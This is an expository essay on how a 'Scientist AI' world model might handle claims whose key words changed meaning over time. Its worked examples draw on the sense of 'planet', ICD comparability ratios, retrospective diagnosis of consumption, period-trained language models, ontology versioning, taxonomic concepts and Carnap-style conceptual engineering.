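| Sources from 1950 | Sources from 2020 | One variable | 1950 sense | 2020 sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 3 | 98.8% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5 | 1.2% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

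If one variable covers both the old and present senses of a word, the answer depends on how many texts the system has from each era. Zichert and Simons note that recent decades often dominate digitised collections, so a pooled answer will usually favour the present sense. Older astronomers will then look unreliable. The Scientist AI is supposed to weight sources by their reliability, so if it misread what astronomers wrote about planets in 1950, it might also discount their measurements of Pluto's orbit.

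### Would a world model learn both senses?

Semantic anchoring assumes that one representation of a statement can serve claims made at many different times. Bengio and colleagues report no experiment with words whose meanings changed over time, so we can only infer from their system's design how it would handle such words.

The design timestamps every communication act, so a model could include a variable for the convention that astronomers followed in each year and let it determine which condition "planet" expresses. Bengio and colleagues require causal laws to stay the same over time. Such a model could meet this requirement, because the law that writers follow the convention of their day would stay the same while the convention changed.

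The prior favours short descriptions, and adding a second sense makes the description longer. The system would therefore learn this model only if the second sense reduces the surprise of the old claims by at least as much as it lengthens the description.

In an efficient code, an event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record. Suppose the system has only the present sense of "planet" and assumes that a claim's author is wrong 10 per cent of the time. It then records a 1950 claim that Pluto is a planet as an error, which takes log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits. If the system also has the 1950 sense, it can record the claim as correct, which takes only log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits. The second sense therefore saves about 3.17 bits per claim. If describing that sense takes, say, 100 bits, including it shortens the total record once there are 32 such claims.

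When each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, the odds reverse abruptly as claims accumulate. After 25 such claims, they are still about 1.8 million to 1 against the word having a second, older sense. After 40, they are more than 100 million to 1 in favour. At 25 claims, even a Predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly would almost rule out the older sense, and so would lack semantic coverage for a query that used the word that way.

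Only claims that are true in one sense and false in the other count towards the 32. "Neptune is a planet" is true in both, so even a million repetitions of it would add nothing to the count. If one old sentence in a hundred makes a claim that counts, the system needs about 3,200 old sentences containing the word. It may well have enough for "planet", but not for a rare technical term or a word whose meaning shifted only slightly.

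Positing a second sense for a word may be easier in practice. A system that has already learned that words change meaning could apply the same method to each new case, and a definition in a text of the period is much stronger evidence than a passing use. But the system also has to consider the simpler explanation that the old authors were wrong, as Ptolemy was when he claimed that the Sun revolves around the Earth. To tell the two explanations apart, it has to check whether the old authors also disagreed with modern ones about the underlying facts, such as how a body moves.

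The cost that is meant to keep mistaken meanings out of the model therefore also works against genuine old ones.

### Bridge coding

When the original records survive, people can measure the effect of a change in meaning directly. Statisticians do this for causes of death when a country adopts a new revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The United States used the ninth revision (ICD-9) for deaths from 1979 to 1998 and the tenth (ICD-10) for deaths from 1999 onward.

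Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, compared the causes that the two revisions assigned to the same 1,852,671 death certificates, about 80 per cent of those from 1996. Statisticians call this bridge coding. For each cause i, it gives a comparability ratio:

Cᵢ = (deaths from i under ICD-10) / (deaths from i under ICD-9)

For influenza and pneumonia together, the ratio was 0.6982. Doctors often list several conditions on a death certificate, and coders must choose the underlying cause, which is the one that started the chain of events leading to death. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did, so if a doctor listed both a stroke and pneumonia, coders using ICD-10 are more likely to choose the stroke.

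Multiplying the 1998 count by the ratio converts it to ICD-10 terms, which removes a false trend:

| US deaths from influenza and pneumonia | 1998 | 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year under its own revision | 91,871 | 63,686 | −30.7% |
| Both years in ICD-10 terms | 64,144 | 63,686 | −0.7% |

Anderson and colleagues' ratios were preliminary. The final ones, in CDC's *Comparability ratio*, are 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease.

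Counts of Alzheimer's deaths are harder to correct. Under ICD-9, coders counted a death as Alzheimer's disease only if the doctor had made a definite diagnosis. They put "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, they count any mention of Alzheimer's. CDC (2001) reported 44,536 Alzheimer's deaths for 1999, nearly double the 22,725 for 1998, and the disease rose from 12th to 8th among the leading causes of death.

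Applying the final ratio to the 1998 figure reduces the increase from 96 to 24 per cent. But that ratio is based on certificates from 1996, and doctors were reporting Alzheimer's-type dementia more often every year. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio for 1998 was probably at least 1.69, which would reduce the increase to 16 per cent or less.

The trend depends on which heading is used, even if the exact ratio between the headings is known for every year. From 1996 to 1998, deaths under the ICD-9 heading for Alzheimer's disease rose by 6 per cent. Adding deaths from presenile dementia, which roughly reproduces the ICD-10 heading, makes the rise 15 per cent. Both figures are correct, so anyone asking about the trend has to specify which heading they mean.

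A comparability ratio also converts only totals, not individual claims. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, close to 1 even though many deaths moved into the category from pneumonia and others moved out, mostly to HIV or tumours of uncertain behaviour. The ratio for pneumonia without influenza was 0.6957. Because some deaths in the new total may have come from other headings, the chance that an ICD-9 pneumonia death is still classified as pneumonia under ICD-10 is at most about 70 per cent. To judge a particular death, a system would need the full table showing how certificates moved between headings. CDC also warns that the ratios may not suit particular ages, races or sexes, because these groups die of different mixtures of causes.

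### Consumption and tuberculosis

Tuberculosis had a ratio of 0.8547, partly because of the word "lupus". When a doctor wrote only "lupus", ICD-9 coders counted the death as tuberculosis, but ICD-10 coders count it as lupus erythematosus, an autoimmune disease. Doctors once commonly used "lupus" for tuberculosis of the skin, and the ICD-9 rule still followed that older sense in 1998.

For earlier centuries, a single word is often the only record of why somebody died. "Consumption" meant an illness in which the patient wasted away, usually with a cough and often spitting blood. Many had tuberculosis of the lungs, but others probably had lung cancer, silicosis or a chronic abscess. Doctors also had other names for tuberculosis elsewhere in the body, such as "scrofula" when it affected the glands of the neck. Robert Koch did not identify the bacterium that causes tuberculosis until 1882.

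Retrospective diagnosis is historians' term for assigning a modern disease to a patient in the past. Suppose a parish register lists 400 deaths, 100 of them from consumption. If 70 to 90 per cent of those 100 people had tuberculosis, and so did 2 to 6 per cent of the other 300, the parish had 76 to 108 tuberculosis deaths. The 100 recorded consumption deaths might therefore be a good estimate of the total, even though up to 30 of those people did not have tuberculosis.

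Many historians of medicine object to such translations. Andrew Cunningham argued in 2002 that people in the past died of whatever their doctors said they died of, because a diagnosis belongs to the medicine of its time. Before Koch, many doctors explained consumption by heredity, temperament and climate. Changing "Consumption runs in families" to "Tuberculosis runs in families" turns a claim about inherited constitution into one about an infection, and loses the writer's reasons for believing it.

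The sociologist Bruno Latour went further. Scientists who examined the mummy of the pharaoh Ramses II in 1976 concluded that he had died of tuberculosis. Latour compared this to saying that he had died of machine-gun fire, since nobody in ancient Egypt knew of either. The comparison fails because ancient Egypt had tuberculosis bacteria but no machine guns. Researchers have recovered the bacteria's DNA from other Egyptian mummies.

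Historians also raise a more practical objection, that doctors recorded the signs their own theories made important, so a symptom missing from their notes may be one that nobody looked for. Bacteria also evolve, so the same infection may have produced different symptoms in the past. These are good reasons to be very uncertain about a retrospective diagnosis, but not to refuse to estimate its probability. To find out whether deaths from tuberculosis were falling before antibiotics, we need one variable that covers the whole period. A system can estimate that variable and still preserve what the doctor meant by storing the original diagnosis.

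### Language models that speak for the past

A language model trained only on old text might help a system work out what an old claim originally meant. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same architecture trained on web text using the same amount of computation. If the two models gave very different probabilities to the same sentence, that could be a sign that a word in it had changed meaning.

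The comparison would need care, because the two sets of text also differ in subject and quality. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages learn only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raises this to 70 per cent. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. The cut-off causes another difficulty for "planet", because astronomers discovered Pluto in February 1930 and talkie's training text covers less than a year of writing about it.

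Later knowledge also got into talkie by accident. The model can state some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could name laws that President Roosevelt signed. Wrongly dated documents and modern footnotes in old books can cause such leaks. Levine and colleagues also used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade talkie's answers when they trained it to converse, and they acknowledge that this makes its behaviour anachronistic. The version without this training is probably the better guide to how people used words.

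Even a model without leaks would represent surviving texts, not everyone alive at the time. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that the researchers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious methodological and historical distortions in talkie.

The simpler approach of asking a modern model to write as if it lived in the past can fail. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905–1914, told it when they were published and asked it to continue in the same style. A model they had trained to date texts most often placed the continuations in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. Continuations by GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880–1914,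 mostly appeared to come from the right period but were less coherent.

Underwood and colleagues then chose topics that people now understand differently, such as beriberi. Many doctors at the time blamed it on a fungus, but we now know it is a vitamin deficiency. They gave expert readers four answers to each question and asked which one came from a real book of the period.

| Source of the answer | Share of times readers chose it as the real one |
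|---|---|
| Real book, 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini with extra training on period passages | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

The extra training cost only $29.50, and the resulting style passed the dating model's check, but readers could still often tell the difference. The output also sometimes showed hindsight, such as by saying that something was "not yet known" in 1914, though newer models may do better.

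However, a system that pools evidence only needs to describe what an old author meant, which may be easier than imitating that author. In *The dynamics of meaning through time*, Alrefaie, Salem and colleagues (2025) asked several models to list a term's meanings decade by decade, and expert judges gave GPT-4o nearly full marks. The study tested only two terms, "data mining" and "Michael Jackson", so it is weak evidence about scientific vocabulary.

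### From an old claim to a common variable

A system can use an old claim as evidence about a present question as follows:

1. Read the claim in its author's sense, and estimate the probability that it is true in that sense.
2. Map that sense to a variable that evidence from both periods bears on, and state how uncertain the mapping is.
3. Combine the result with the other evidence about that variable.

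Suppose a doctor's note from 1840 records that a patient had consumption, and the common variable is whether the patient had tuberculosis. In this invented example, half of all patients with a long chest illness had tuberculosis. Of the patients with tuberculosis, 90 per cent had consumption in the 1840 sense, as did 30 per cent of those without it. The doctor was right 90 per cent of the time about whether a patient had consumption in that sense.

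The probability of the note is 0.82 if the patient had tuberculosis (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.34 if not (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). The note therefore multiplies the odds of tuberculosis by 0.82/0.34, or about 2.4. If the system assumed that "consumption" meant tuberculosis, it would multiply the odds by 9.

Archaeologists later test the patient's bones for DNA from the bacterium and find none. Their test detects 60 per cent of real cases and gives a false positive in 2 per cent of other people.

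| Evidence so far | Consumption, 1840 sense | Tuberculosis, with the mapping | Tuberculosis, if the words meant the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Doctor's note | 93% | 71% | 90% |
| Doctor's note and negative test | 89% | 50% | 79% |

By the end, the doctor's claim is still very probably true in the sense the doctor meant, but there is about an even chance that the patient had tuberculosis.

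The system should combine old claims that share a sense before mapping them. Suppose ten doctors independently agree that the patient had consumption. The system can then be almost certain that the patient had it in the 1840 sense, but the probability of tuberculosis before the DNA test rises only to 75 per cent, because 30 per cent of patients without tuberculosis also had consumption. If the system mapped each note separately and multiplied the odds by 2.4 ten times, it would wrongly conclude that tuberculosis was more than 6,000 times as likely as not, because it would treat the difference in meaning between "consumption" and "tuberculosis" as an independent source of error in each note.

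The same procedure removes the conflict between the two astronomers. The 1950 claim is good evidence that Pluto is a large body orbiting the Sun, but poor evidence that it has cleared its orbit, because the 1950 sense of "planet" did not require that. The 2020 astronomer can therefore accept everything the earlier claim implies about Pluto itself. Some old terms, such as "phlogiston", may have no modern variable close enough for a useful mapping. The system can then keep a claim that uses such a term in its original sense, labeled to distinguish it from later uses of the word, and leave it out of the pool.

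## How do databases keep track of concepts that change?

Biologists and doctors already label concepts this way, because they share databases that must last for decades while terms change. These databases usually give each concept an identifier as well as a name. In the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do, one concept has the name "mitochondrion" and the identifier GO:0005739, according to Gene Ontology's *GO term elements*. Researchers who find that a protein works in mitochondria attach the identifier to the protein's record. Curators can later rename the concept without editing the record.

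An identifier is safest if it has no meaning of its own. For example, the Planetary Science Institute lists an identifier for Pluto in NASA's planetary data system that contains the words "dwarf planet". If astronomers reclassified Pluto as a planet, NASA would have to either replace the identifier, which could break links to it, or keep a misleading one.

### Keep the identifier or issue a new one?

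When curators change a definition, they have to decide whether the concept keeps its identifier. If it does, every old record takes on the new definition, even if the people who made it meant something else. If the curators issue a new identifier, the old records keep their meaning, but somebody has to work out how the two concepts are related.

The OBO Foundry sets common rules for biomedical ontologies, which are structured vocabularies like the Gene Ontology. Its *Principle* on the stability of term meaning requires a new identifier if a changed definition would apply to substantially different things. Corrections of grammar or clarity don't need one, and neither do new discoveries. For example, one vocabulary defines a phosphoprotein as a protein with at least one amino acid that carries a phosphate group. If a study finds 2,000 more such proteins, the identifier stays the same, because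 the definition already covered them. The 2006 vote on "planet" would have required a new identifier under this rule. The Foundry leaves borderline cases to the developers of each ontology.

### Retired concepts

Gene Ontology curators make a term obsolete if it is out of scope, misleadingly named or defined, or better represented in another way. They keep its identifier, remove its links to other terms, record the reason and suggest replacements if they can. For example, they made GO:0000005, "ribosomal chaperone activity", obsolete because it was listed as a molecular function but described a class of gene products and a biological process, according to the entry shown by INCAtools, a software project.

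A retired term can point to other terms in two ways. According to Cell Ontology's *Keep terms up-to-date*, software can safely move records from the retired term to the one named in a "replaced by" pointer, while a "consider" pointer lists candidates for a person to choose from. Editors also have to maintain these pointers. Gene Ontology's *Merging Ontology Terms* describes an obsolete term that pointed to a second term, which an editor then merged into a third. An automatic check reported an error, and the editor had to redirect the obsolete term's pointer to the third term.

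Hospitals use SNOMED CT, a much larger vocabulary, to code patient records. Its curators retire a concept if correcting its name might change its meaning, but if they are only fixing a spelling mistake they retire just the description, as SNOMED International's *Concept Inactivation* explains. SNOMED International's *Historical Association Reference Sets* defines the links from retired concepts to active ones. The main ones are:

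| Link | When curators use it |
|---|---|
| Same as | The retired concept duplicates an active one |
| Replaced by | The retired concept was wrong or obsolete, and there is a single replacement |
| Possibly equivalent to | The retired concept was ambiguous, and each target is one possible meaning |
| Possibly replaced by | The retired concept is outdated, and there are two or more possible replacements |
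| Partially equivalent to | A record needs all the targets together to express the original idea |

Links can form chains. According to SNOMED International's *Outdated Concept*, if A is replaced by B, and B later turns out to be possibly equivalent to C or D, then A is also possibly equivalent to C or D.

Even a "replaced by" link doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. In one of SNOMED International's examples, "Normal variation in position" replaces "Evans and Lloyd-Thomas syndrome". The modern judgement that this is normal may be right, but a doctor who used the old code was recording a syndrome. Recoding can also add information. SNOMED International's *POSSIBLY_EQUIVALENT_TO* discusses records that would move to the code for "inhalational anthrax", although the old code didn't specify that the disease affected the lungs. As with old diagnoses of consumption, a world model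 should therefore keep the original code alongside the new one.

### Versions in OWL

Many of these vocabularies are available in OWL, the standard web language for ontologies. In OWL 2, an ontology can have one identifier that stays the same across versions and another for each version. Developers can also name the previous version and state whether the new one is compatible with it. Reasoning software does not check these compatibility statements.

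The version identifier belongs to the whole ontology. A term normally keeps the same identifier in every version, with a "deprecated" label if curators have retired it, so a user who wants to know exactly how an ontology defined a term needs both the term's identifier and the version's. The version can matter even if the term's definition stays the same. Gene Ontology's *Best Practices* warns that curators often move terms within the hierarchy. Any gene linked to a moved term then counts under different broader terms. Gene Ontology's *Principles for Modifying an Existing Ontology Term* tells curators that a move must not significantly change the term's meaning.

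### Dates and ranks in Wikidata

Wikidata, the free database that volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia, consists of statements that give an item's value for some property. Editors can add qualifiers to a statement, such as the dates 1960 and 1965 for the start and end of George C. Scott's marriage to Colleen Dewhurst. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, counted about 1.6 billion statements at the start of 2025, about 20 per cent of them with qualifiers.

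Each statement also has a rank. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* reserves the "preferred" rank for the most current value or the one that best reflects consensus, and "normal" is the default. Editors mark a statement "deprecated" if it contains an error or records something people once believed that was never correct, such as the Earth being the centre of the cosmos. Ordinary searches leave deprecated statements out. A statement that used to be true gets an end date instead. *Help:Deprecation* gives the examples of a population figure after a new census, a marriage after a divorce and a job after retirement.

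Neither method suits Pluto's former status. If an editor gives "Pluto is a planet" an end date of 2006, the database records it the same way as a marriage that ended in divorce, and a program could infer that Pluto itself changed that year. If the editor deprecates the statement, astronomers in 1950 appear to have been wrong about Pluto, as earlier astronomers were about the Earth.

Dating the definitions would be clearer. The database could record that Pluto is a planet by the usage of 1950 and a dwarf planet by the definition of 2006, with no end date for either. A separate statement would record when astronomers used each definition. Wikidata already has a qualifier for the method used to determine a value, so its format could include a similar one for definitions.

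Many statements have no dates. In *Tracing Organisation Evolution in Wikidata*, van Erp, Zhu and Provatorova (2025) examined roughly 239,000 statements about businesses, including their names, chief executives and numbers of employees. Only 4.7 per cent had a start date, 2.6 per cent an end date and 6.4 per cent a single date.

### Species names and the works that define them

Species names are a harder case because biologists keep using them after redrawing the groups they apply to. When taxonomists split a species, one of the parts keeps the old name. Some biologists therefore cite a name with the work that defines it, joining the two with "sec.", short for the Latin *secundum* ("according to"). They call the combination a taxonomic concept. TDWG's *Taxon Concept Standard (TCS) List of Terms*, an international data standard, requires every taxonomic concept to have a name and a source.

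*Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned* (Franz, Pier and colleagues, 2016) compares the classifications that the zoologist Colin Groves published in 1993 and 2005. It uses five relations, exactly one of which holds between any two groups. The examples come mostly from *Microcebus*, the mouse lemurs of Madagascar.

| 2005 concept | Relation | 1993 concept |
|---|---|---|
| *Mirza coquereli* | is equal to | *Microcebus coquereli* |
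| Primates | includes | Primates |
| *Microcebus murinus* | is included in | *Microcebus murinus* |
| *Microcebus* | overlaps | *Microcebus* |
| *Microcebus sambiranensis* | is disjoint from | *Microcebus* |

Groves had moved one species to a new genus, *Mirza*, without changing which animals belonged to that species. He had also split the 1993 concept of *Microcebus murinus* into three species, one of which kept the name, and added four species based on new specimens.

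Franz and colleagues entered nine relations between the mouse lemur concepts by hand, along with the assumption that each genus consists of exactly the species listed under it. A program then worked out the relation for all 44 pairs of concepts. For example, the two versions of *Microcebus* overlap, because they share some species but only the 1993 version contains *coquereli* and only the 2005 version contains the four additions.

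For the whole primate order, 402 relations entered by hand were enough to determine how all 153,111 pairs were related. The two classifications shared 281 names at the same rank, and 78 of these (28 per cent) had changed meaning. Nineteen concepts had kept their meaning but changed their name.

The last row of the table depends on whether one compares the groups' listed members or their defining characteristics. Franz and colleagues compared members. Comparing characteristics would make *Microcebus sambiranensis* part of the 1993 genus. Nobody had described the species then, but Franz and colleagues think that Groves would quite likely have called it a mouse lemur if he had seen it. Jansen and Franz (2018), in *Descriptions of four new species of Minyomerus*, compared characteristics and treated this genus of weevils as unchanged, although they had added four species. This approach is better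 for judging old sentences because it follows the intension of the term. It would also lower the rate of change somewhat, since "Primates" itself counts among the 78 only because people had discovered new species.

### A faster method and a split deermouse

Entering relations by hand is slow. Rees, Franz and Sterner (2026), in *A scalable exemplar-based method for aligning biological taxonomies*, automated the work by using type specimens, the preserved individuals that anchor species names. Their software finds specimens that it can place in both lists and compares how each list groups them. If a species in one list contains the same specimens as a species in the other, the software treats the two as equal.

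Rees and colleagues aligned the Mammal Diversity Database with the 2024 Catalogue of Life in under 30 seconds. They found 6,129 pairs of species that were equal or overlapped. The two species were equal in 5,175 pairs, one included the other in 832, and they only partly overlapped in 122. The 954 unequal pairs are 16 per cent of the total, but this is not the share of species that changed, because a single split produces several pairs. Another 1,187 species had no known counterpart. The method can miss changes when no specimen falls in the part of a species that moved, and Rees and colleagues did not measure its accuracy.

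One of the splits concerns the deermouse *Peromyscus maniculatus*. The Catalogue of Life treats it as a single species, while the Mammal Diversity Database divides it into four and keeps the old name only for mice in the eastern United States. Biologists often name *P. maniculatus* as the main carrier of a hantavirus that caused a deadly 1990s outbreak in the Four Corners region, where Arizona, Colorado, New Mexico and Utah meet. In the newer classification, the deermouse of that region is *P. sonoriensis*.

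### Attaching a definition to a query

A query such as "*Peromyscus maniculatus* lives in the Four Corners region" could carry two labels, one for the definition of its main term and one for the date of the facts it concerns.

| Definition | Date of the facts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of Life, 2024 | 1993 | Close to 1 |
| Mammal Diversity Database, version 2.0 | 1993 | Close to 0 |

With separate labels, a user can apply a recent definition to an earlier state of the world, which they cannot express clearly with a single date. Both labels could go into the context x in the Scientist AI's formula.

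The relation between two definitions also determines which evidence a system can transfer from one to the other. An animal correctly identified as *Microcebus murinus* in the 2005 sense was certainly one in the 1993 sense, but an animal that fits the 1993 sense may not fit the 2005 one. In 2015 the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which collects species records from around the world, held about 540 records under that name, dating from 1883 to 2011. To use them, a system needs to know which sense the person who identified each animal had in mind.

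Most writers do not say which version of a concept they are using, so a system will usually have to infer it. Even species checklists rarely cite the defining description unambiguously, as Rees and colleagues note, and TDWG's *TCS 2 Implementation Experience Report* (2025) describes mappings between concepts as a seldom-used feature. Suppose a report of a deermouse gives no location, and there is a 70 per cent chance that its author used the broad definition. If 20 per cent of deermice in the broad sense also belong to the narrow species, and the author identified the animal correctly, the probability that it was *P. maniculatus* in the narrow sense is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44. Knowing where the animal was caught would help much more than a better estimate of the 70 per cent.

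Curators can also disagree about how definitions are related. Franz and colleagues stress that their relations are not "objective" and that other experts might align the same classifications differently. *Reasoning over Taxonomic Change* explains that an expert who is unsure can join relations with "or", as in "equal to or includes". This doesn't record how likely each option is, so a world model would need to add probabilities.

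Finally, the words in a definition can change meaning too. Curators can define one term by the identifiers of others, but those definitions eventually rely on ordinary words or examples. Falquet and Aljalbout found that only 148 of Wikidata's 300 most important qualifiers had a description that mentioned their use as qualifiers, so they had to work out what many of the qualifiers meant from how editors used them. A preserved specimen contains no words, so it avoids this problem. But a specimen alone doesn't determine which kind a word names, which is called the qua problem. For example, *Microcebus murinus* had the same type specimen in 1993 and 2005, but Groves still narrowed the species.

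## Does an answer in improved terms still answer the question?

Database curators can retire a badly defined term and suggest a better one. A world model could similarly work out a clearer or more useful meaning for a user's words and answer in that sense. Philosophers call the deliberate assessment and improvement of concepts conceptual engineering. They have argued since the 1960s about whether an answer in improved terms still answers the original question.

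### Carnap's explication

"Explication" is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1950 term for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. It starts with clarifying the old term, because people often use one word in several ways. Explicating "salt", for example, requires specifying whether the word means what cooks call salt or the much larger class of compounds that chemists call salts. "Sodium chloride" is a good replacement only for the cook's word.

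Carnap judged a proposed replacement by four criteria:

- similarity: it should apply in most of the cases where people used the old term, though Carnap allowed considerable differences
- exactness: it should have clear rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts
- fruitfulness: it should help scientists to state many general laws, or mathematicians to prove many theorems
- simplicity: it should be as simple as the other criteria allow.

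People once called almost any animal that lives in water a fish, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, roughly a cold-blooded animal that has a backbone and keeps its gills all its life. The new concept is less similar to the old one because it leaves out whales, but Carnap thought the change worthwhile. Animals with gills and cold blood have much more in common than animals that live in water, so zoologists can make more generalizations about them.

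Carnap's other main example is warmth. People compare warmth by feel, but physicists replaced these comparisons with temperature, which a thermometer measures as a number. The two sometimes differ. A moderately heated room feels warm to someone who comes in from the snow and cool to someone from an overheated room, though its temperature is the same. Carnap accepted such mismatches because temperature is exact and appears in many laws.

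Carnap held that an explication can be more or less satisfactory for its purpose, but not true or false. A system therefore cannot choose a definition by calculating which one is most likely to be correct.

### "Is this lake polluted?"

Suppose a user asks whether a lake is polluted. Each 100 millilitres of its water contains 200 *E. coli*, a gut bacterium. A factory that closed years ago also left mercury in the lake, and the mercury has built up in the fish.

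To clarify "polluted", the system can start from cases most speakers agree on. A lake full of sewage is polluted, and a lake that is muddy after rain is not. The word usually implies that people put the harmful substance there, so arsenic from natural rock is a doubtful case. Ordinary usage doesn't specify whether the risk has to be to swimmers, people who drink the water, people who eat the fish, or the fish themselves. The table compares three possible replacements.

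| Proposed definition of "polluted" | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity | This lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains any detectable man-made chemical | Poor, since nearly every lake qualifies | Depends on the instrument | Low | High | Polluted |
| Has more than 1,000 *E. coli* per 100 ml | Fair, but misses chemical spills | High | Predicts illness in swimmers | High | Not polluted |
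| Human activity has pushed some substance or microbe above a safety limit for people or wildlife | Good | High, if there is a limit for each substance | Predicts several kinds of harm | Low | Polluted |

Carnap ranked simplicity last but gave no formula for weighing the other criteria against each other. Officials who monitor beaches could reasonably define pollution by the bacterial count, which is cheap to measure and predicts the illnesses they want to prevent. If the system used their definition, it might return a probability of 0.02 for "This lake is polluted". That would be accurate in the officials' sense, but a user planning to eat trout from the lake would draw the wrong conclusion.

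Two definitions can agree about most cases and still disagree about many of the cases people ask about. Suppose two definitions classify 950 of a region's 1,000 lakes the same way and disagree about the other 50. People have more reason to ask about a lake with an old factory on its shore than about a mountain lake that everyone knows is clean. If people are ten times as likely to ask about each disputed lake as about each of the others, about a third of all queries (500 out of 1,450) will concern disputed lakes.

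### Strawson's objection and Haslanger's reforms

The philosopher Peter Strawson criticised Carnap's method in 1963. In the best-known passage, quoted in Kocurek's *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, he wrote that giving people exact scientific concepts is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart.

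The philosopher Amie Thomasson points out that Carnap and Strawson had different roles for concepts in mind. Carnap wanted concepts that would work better in science. Strawson thought philosophers should explain the concepts people already have, and no replacement can do that. Most philosophers who now discuss Strawson's objection accept that some improvement is legitimate and ask how much is too much.

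Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, illustrates the problem with a philosopher called Erika, who asks whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. At first she uses "free will" to mean the capacity to do otherwise. During her research she decides that defining it as being the sole source of one's actions fits people's judgements better, and she answers that free will and determinism are compatible. Her answer doesn't settle the question for someone who wanted to know whether they could ever have acted differently.

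Other reformers have social aims. In 2000 the philosopher Sally Haslanger proposed, roughly, that a woman is someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. She wanted a concept that would help people recognise and fight injustice, and argued that everyday concepts are vague enough to allow such changes. She also acknowledged the risk of answering "questions that weren't being asked".

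The query "Are all women subordinated?" shows the risk. In the ordinary sense of "women", a careful answer would draw on evidence about incomes, laws and violence in many societies, but in Haslanger's sense the answer is yes by definition. Researchers who have agreed to use her sense will not be misled, but other users would mistake a probability of 1 for a striking empirical discovery.

### Why a new extension does not settle the matter

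Topic continuity is whatever must stay the same for people who use a word in different senses to be discussing the same subject. Applying the word to the same things is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Cleaning up a lake can change which lakes are polluted without changing the subject, while "gold" and "the most malleable metal" apply to the same thing but can raise different questions.

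The philosopher Sarah Sawyer compares "meat", which meant nearly any solid food until about the thirteenth century, with "fish", which still included whales in the seventeenth. If we argued with a medieval cook about whether bread is meat, we would be talking about different things. Arguing with a seventeenth-century sailor about whether whales are fish seems more worthwhile, because we could discuss what whales are like and which animals they most resemble. Both words have lost a large part of their extension, but only "meat" clearly seems to have changed its subject.

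### Topics, functions and kinds

Herman Cappelen explains such differences in terms of topics, which are coarser than extensions or intensions. Two people share a topic if a third person can correctly report them as having said the same thing. For example, suppose one speaker says "Serena is strong", meaning strong for a tennis player, and another says it meaning strong for a celebrity. We can report that both said Serena is strong, although "strong" had a different extension each time.

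Belleri tests this idea on definitions of torture. Under a United Nations convention, torture includes inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. A 2002 memorandum from the US Justice Department, since withdrawn, required pain as intense as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important body function. If a prisoner's organs failed under interrogation, people using either definition would report that the prisoner was tortured, and a journalist could write that they said the same thing. If the pain had been severe but below the memorandum's threshold, their reports would have contradicted each other, and the journalist would have had good reason to write that they had never said the same thing. Belleri concludes that judgements about whether people said the same thing are too unstable to settle whether they share a topic.

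Because of this instability, a system that records only that both sources said the prisoner was tortured might count them as two confirmations of one claim, even though they defined torture differently. Storing each report as a communication act, with its exact words and definition, preserves the difference.

Haslanger, Thomasson and others think that a subject continues if the concept keeps its function. "Family" now applies to more kinds of household than it once did, but Haslanger thinks it still helps people understand how households organise domestic life, such as raising children and sharing property. Belleri, in *‘You’re changing the subject’*, replies that we can describe a function broadly or narrowly. We can say that the function of "marriage" is to pick out unions in which adults take on certain duties of care, or, more narrowly, that it was once to pick out such unions in a legal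 order built around heterosexual couples. The narrowly described function has changed, but neither description is clearly the right one.

A user can often remove this difficulty by explaining why they are asking. If they want to eat the fish, a definition of "polluted" that ignores mercury does not serve their purpose, whatever function the word has in general. But concepts with the same function can still classify a case differently. Both thresholds for hypertension are meant to identify people at higher risk of heart disease and stroke, but a patient with a pressure of 135/85 has the condition by only one of them.

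In Sawyer's view, the continuity comes from outside the speaker, because the kinds that exist in the world determine what a concept is about, much as Putnam thought they do for "water". She thinks reformers change only the beliefs that people associate with the concept. On this view, people in 1950 who thought that marriage could only be between a man and a woman were mistaken about marriage, not using a different concept. Belleri objects that the way people describe something can also affect what they are discussing. Sawyer's account is weakest for terms that committees define, because there is no natural boundary at a blood pressure of 130, and astronomers defining "planet" in 2006 had several real groups of bodies to choose from.

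### What is changing and what people are discussing

Kocurek argues that replacing a concept need not change the subject, because whether it does depends on the question under discussion. He distinguishes a conceptual tool, such as a particular definition, from the role it fills, such as being the meaning of the word "planet". In 2006 astronomers kept this role but filled it with a new definition. They could also have kept the old definition and given it a new label, perhaps "classical planet".

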